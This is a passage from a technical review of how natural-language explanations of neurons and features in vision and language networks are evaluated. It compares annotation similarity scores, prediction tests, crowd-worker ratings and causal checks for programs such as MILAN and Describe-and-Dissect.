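where $p(d\mid E)$ is the estimated probability that a person would write $d$ about those regions, $p(d)$ is the probability that a person would write it about any neuron, and $\lambda$ is 0.2. Subtracting the second term favours specific descriptions over ones that people might write about anything.

The three workers often described the same neuron in different words. For one neuron they wrote "whiskers of animals and flowers", "items with many thin lines in a row" and "lines radiating out from a common nucleus", which may all be accurate descriptions of the images.

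The study used BERTScore to measure how closely the annotators' descriptions matched each other and how closely the generated descriptions matched the annotators'. This table covers four networks, each left out of MILAN's training when MILAN was tested on that network. Network Dissection is an older program that picks a label from a fixed list of concepts.

| Network (training images) | Annotators with each other | MILAN with annotators | Network Dissection with annotators |
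|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| AlexNet (Places) | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-152 (ImageNet) | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| ResNet-152 (Places) | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

Across all seven networks, agreement between annotators was 0.17 to 0.27. MILAN's descriptions were closer to the annotators' descriptions than those were to each other. On ResNet-152, the same was true of a program that can only pick labels from a list. As in the photo-critique study, scoring above the human baseline doesn't show that either program writes better descriptions than people do, and MILAN had also learned the annotators' style.

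It is also unclear whether 0.25 is low. On rescaled BERTScore, zero is the score expected for two random sentences, but these annotations are all short phrases about parts of pictures, so two annotations of different neurons might score well above zero. Hernandez and colleagues do not report that baseline, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the agreement comes from describing the same neuron.

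The MILAN paper treats these scores mainly as a sanity check and also tests whether the descriptions are useful. In that test, a classifier learned from pictures, half of which had the correct answer written in a corner, and was then tested on pictures with random words there. Deleting 13 neurons that MILAN had described as responding to text raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. Deleting neurons chosen without the descriptions raised it by less than one point. This is better evidence than the scores that the descriptions were right, though only for neurons that respond to text.

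Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, later tried a very simple baseline, which was to label every neuron "depictions". They compared it with MILAN, with CLIP-Dissect, which picks a label from a list, and with their own program, Describe-and-Dissect. That program captions a neuron's top images, has a language model summarise the captions, and tests the summaries on newly generated pictures. The comparison used 103 neurons in ResNet-152, chosen because at least two of their three MILAN annotations were similar. The table gives the average similarity to the annotations, using two embedding models and raw BERTScore:

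| Description | CLIP cosine | mpnet cosine | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.770 | 0.139 | 0.847 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.739 | 0.197 | 0.837 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.777 | 0.109 | 0.849 |
| "Depictions" for every neuron | 0.786 | 0.250 | 0.854 |
| Annotators with each other | 0.788 | 0.122 | 0.848 |

A label that carries no information about any particular neuron beats all three programs on every score. On mpnet cosine, it is twice as close to the annotations as the annotations are to each other. Bai and colleagues attribute this to noisy annotations and conclude that the collection is unreliable for comparing programs. The scores are probably also part of the problem, because they are low when people describe the same thin lines in different words, and more careful annotators would not fix that.

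An LLM judge can be told to watch for vague descriptions. For example, *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) prompts its judge to be cautious with explanations such as "things" and "important words".

### Neurons with known labels

Each output neuron in an image classifier has a known function. For example, developers train ResNet-50 so that each of its 1,000 output neurons is most active for one class of object, and the network's answer is the class whose neuron is most active. Developers don't assign functions to the hidden neurons, which develop whatever functions help the network during training, so there is no list of correct labels for them.

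Bai and colleagues compared descriptions of all 1,000 output neurons with the class names. They excluded methods that choose labels from a list, because the list might contain the class names. Describe-and-Dissect had an average mpnet cosine of 0.459, compared with 0.279 for MILAN. It also scored higher on CLIP cosine (0.760 to 0.708) and BERTScore (0.829 to 0.821).

A class name is a better reference than one annotator's guess, but it gives only what the neuron is meant to detect. Hernandez and colleagues mention a model that classified an apple with "iPod" written on it as an iPod. The class name would be an incomplete description of a neuron that responded this way.

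Good results on output neurons may also fail to carry over to hidden ones. When Bai and colleagues made their program caption images with single words from a fixed list, its mpnet cosine on output neurons fell only from 0.459 to 0.447. But they judged from examples that single words were much too limited for hidden neurons.

### Predicting when a neuron will be active

In a prediction test, a person or model reads the description and predicts which new inputs will activate the neuron. Researchers then run the network on those inputs and compare the predictions with the neuron's actual activations. The test uses no reference text, so the description's wording matters only if it changes the predictions.

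*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds only to pets, tested on images of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Precision is the share of images fitting the description that activate the neuron, and recall is the share of activating images that fit the description.

| Description | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
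| Dog | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Cat | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Animal | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

A test that uses only the images that activate the neuron most measures recall alone, so "animal" would get full marks.

In the best-known prediction test, from 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 explain about 300,000 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then used each explanation to predict the neuron's activation on every token of ten text excerpts. Five contained the neuron's strongest activations and five were random. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

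Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked 300 explanations that had scored at least 0.8, which put them in the top 0.6 per cent. To look for false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation, put them in sentences, and measured whether the neuron activated. To look for misses, they searched a large collection of texts for strings that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the explanation covered them. They checked the test sentences by hand and found more than 95 per cent valid.

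Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50, for an F1 of 0.56. So about a third of the strings that fitted an explanation did not activate the neuron, and the explanation missed half of the strings that did activate it. For example, a neuron explained as "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so the original explanations did contain information about their neurons.

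Huang and colleagues show why the original scores missed these errors. A neuron might respond only to "2000" while its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in 100 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of five random excerpts does is $1-0.99^5$, or about 5 per cent. The other 95 per cent of the time, the excerpts cannot reveal the error.

However, their own test is strict because it counts any activation above zero, while the explanations were based mainly on strong activations. Some of the misses may therefore be weak responses. Among the 300 explanations, F1 correlated with the original score at only −0.1. This is weak evidence against the original score, because all the scores were between 0.8 and 1, so there was little variation to correlate with.

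Oikarinen and colleagues found the same weakness with real neurons and data labels. They took the best label for each neuron and added random inputs to double the number counted as matching it, which should make any score worse. Correlation over ordinary samples fell for 99.9 per cent of neurons. When half the sample came from the inputs with the strongest activations, it fell for only 60 per cent. Only five of the 18 measures they tested passed both this check and one that removed half of the correct matches: ordinary correlation, cosine similarity, F1 and two related measures.

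### Scoring well without the explanation

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tested how well a simple rule could do at *fuzzing* without using the explanation. In fuzzing, an LLM sees excerpts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. For 500 features of the language model GPT-2 small, LLMs had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on active and inactive examples) of 0.838. But the inactive examples had an average of 3.6 marks and the active ones 1.9, so a rule that only counted marks reached 0.969.

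That rule was given the number of marks in the inactive examples. A version without this information scored 0.902 on 500 other features, while the LLMs scored 0.844.

Chen found no sign that the LLMs relied on this shortcut. When active and inactive examples had similar marks, one LLM's score barely changed. The study also did not show that published rankings of features or methods are wrong. But a balanced accuracy of 0.84 is hard to interpret when a rule that ignores the explanation can score higher.

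A useful control is to give the predictor an explanation of a different feature. On new excerpts for 49 features, the predictions of a commercial model called Jev had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it was given the right explanations and 0.013 when the explanations were shuffled. For a small open Llama model, the correlations were 0.194 and 0.019. The large drops show that both models' predictions depended on the explanations.

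Predictability doesn't show that a network learned something interesting. Chen cites studies in which features from randomly initialised language models scored nearly as well as features from trained ones.

### People as raters and as predictors

Bai and colleagues collected ratings for 1,000 hidden neurons, with three crowd workers per neuron. Each worker saw the ten images that activated the neuron most and rated four descriptions from 1 to 5. On ResNet-50, the average ratings were 4.15 for Describe-and-Dissect, 3.67 for CLIP-Dissect, 3.21 for MILAN and 3.14 for Network Dissection. The researchers discarded the 27 per cent of responses in which the worker's choice of best description was not among those they had rated highest. These ratings measure how well a description fits the top images. Like recall, they don't measure whether it also fits images that don't activate the neuron.

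Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, gave workers the simpler task of ticking which images in a set fitted a description. They then correlated the ticks with the neuron's activations. The study tested descriptions from five programs for 200 neurons across two networks, or 1,000 pairs of neuron and description. Two workers judged each of 90 images per pair, and the 180,000 judgements cost $720 in total.

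Ticking images sounds easy, but the workers made mistakes on about 13 per cent of images in a pilot. If a concept appears in one image in 1,000, a worker who looked at 1,000 random images would wrongly tick about 130 and correctly tick at most one. The researchers therefore used SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, to choose more informative images. They also combined the two answers with Bayes' rule. If the concept has a 1 per cent chance of being in an image before anyone looks, the probability after two ticks is

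$$\frac{0.01\times0.87^2}{0.01\times0.87^2+0.99\times0.13^2}\approx0.31.$$

Even when both workers tick the image, they are more likely to be wrong than right.

People have also predicted activations for language features, in much smaller studies. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read descriptions of 30 neurons and judged whether each neuron would be active on a given passage. Their averaged answers were right for 27 of the 30 passages, or 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 74 to 97 per cent. In all three errors, the passage activated the neuron but the experts had predicted that it would not. The neurons came from the 60 with the highest automatic scores, so experts would probably make less accurate predictions from typical descriptions.

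*C²R* (2026) compared human predictions with those of GPT-5-mini. Three annotators each made 450 predictions for 30 features. The model matched people on 97.3 per cent of predictions, but the correlation between the resulting human and model scores was 0.74. The correlation can be this low despite the high agreement because each feature had only about 15 predictions, so one different answer changes its score by nearly seven percentage points. If most features have similar scores, a few such changes are enough to alter their order. The model can therefore replace people more safely for single predictions than for ranking features.

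### Where the tests agree and clash

Researchers have run several of these tests on three of the description programs. All the results below come from networks trained on ImageNet, but the networks and layers vary, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Test | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore with human annotations | 0.847 | 0.837 | 0.849 |
| mpnet cosine with the same annotations | 0.139 | 0.197 | 0.109 |
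| mpnet cosine with class names | 0.279 | Not tested | 0.459 |
| Human rating against top images | 3.21 | 3.67 | 4.15 |
| Correlation with activations, SigLIP judging images | 0.092 | 0.190 | 0.153 |
| Correlation with activations, workers judging images | Not tested | 0.150 | 0.158 |

Describe-and-Dissect beats MILAN on every test that includes both, except the one that measures mpnet cosine similarity to the annotations. The label "depictions" won that comparison, so its result is weak evidence against the results of the other tests.

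Describe-and-Dissect and CLIP-Dissect are harder to rank. People clearly preferred Describe-and-Dissect when they saw only the top images. In the prediction test with workers, the two were practically tied on ResNet-50 (each figure has a standard error of 0.013), but CLIP-Dissect led by 0.123 to 0.067 on the vision transformer. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that programs that look only at a neuron's strongest activations write overly specific descriptions that miss its weaker activations. That would explain why such descriptions do better in ratings than in prediction. The crowd study also used a different language model in Describe-and-Dissect, which may have affected its results.

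The automatic and human prediction tests agree fairly well. On the vision transformer, all five programs ranked in the same order with SigLIP as with the workers. On ResNet-50, Describe-and-Dissect ranked fourth with SigLIP and second with the workers. Linear Explanations came first in every case, but it uses SigLIP to help select its descriptions, and two of the crowd study's researchers created it. Its lead was smaller when the final scores used the workers' answers without SigLIP's estimates.

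A description can pass all these tests without explaining how the neuron affects the network's output. Huang and colleagues tested this by swapping a neuron's activation between prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and checking whether the model's answer changed accordingly. They found little or no effect, even for highly scored explanations.

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the model's output. In its example, a feature is active on words about cats, but strengthening it makes the model more likely to write words such as "cute". The two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7 per cent of the features for which both were reliable.

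For 40 features, two researchers experienced with sparse autoencoders rated how well the program had explained the link between the two sides. They didn't see each other's ratings or the LLM judge's scores. The judge's scores had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with their ratings. With 40 features, the 95 per cent interval for the higher figure is roughly 0.67 to 0.90. The judge scores each explanation against evidence the program has already collected, so this agreement doesn't show that the explanation would predict the effect of strengthening the feature in a new context.
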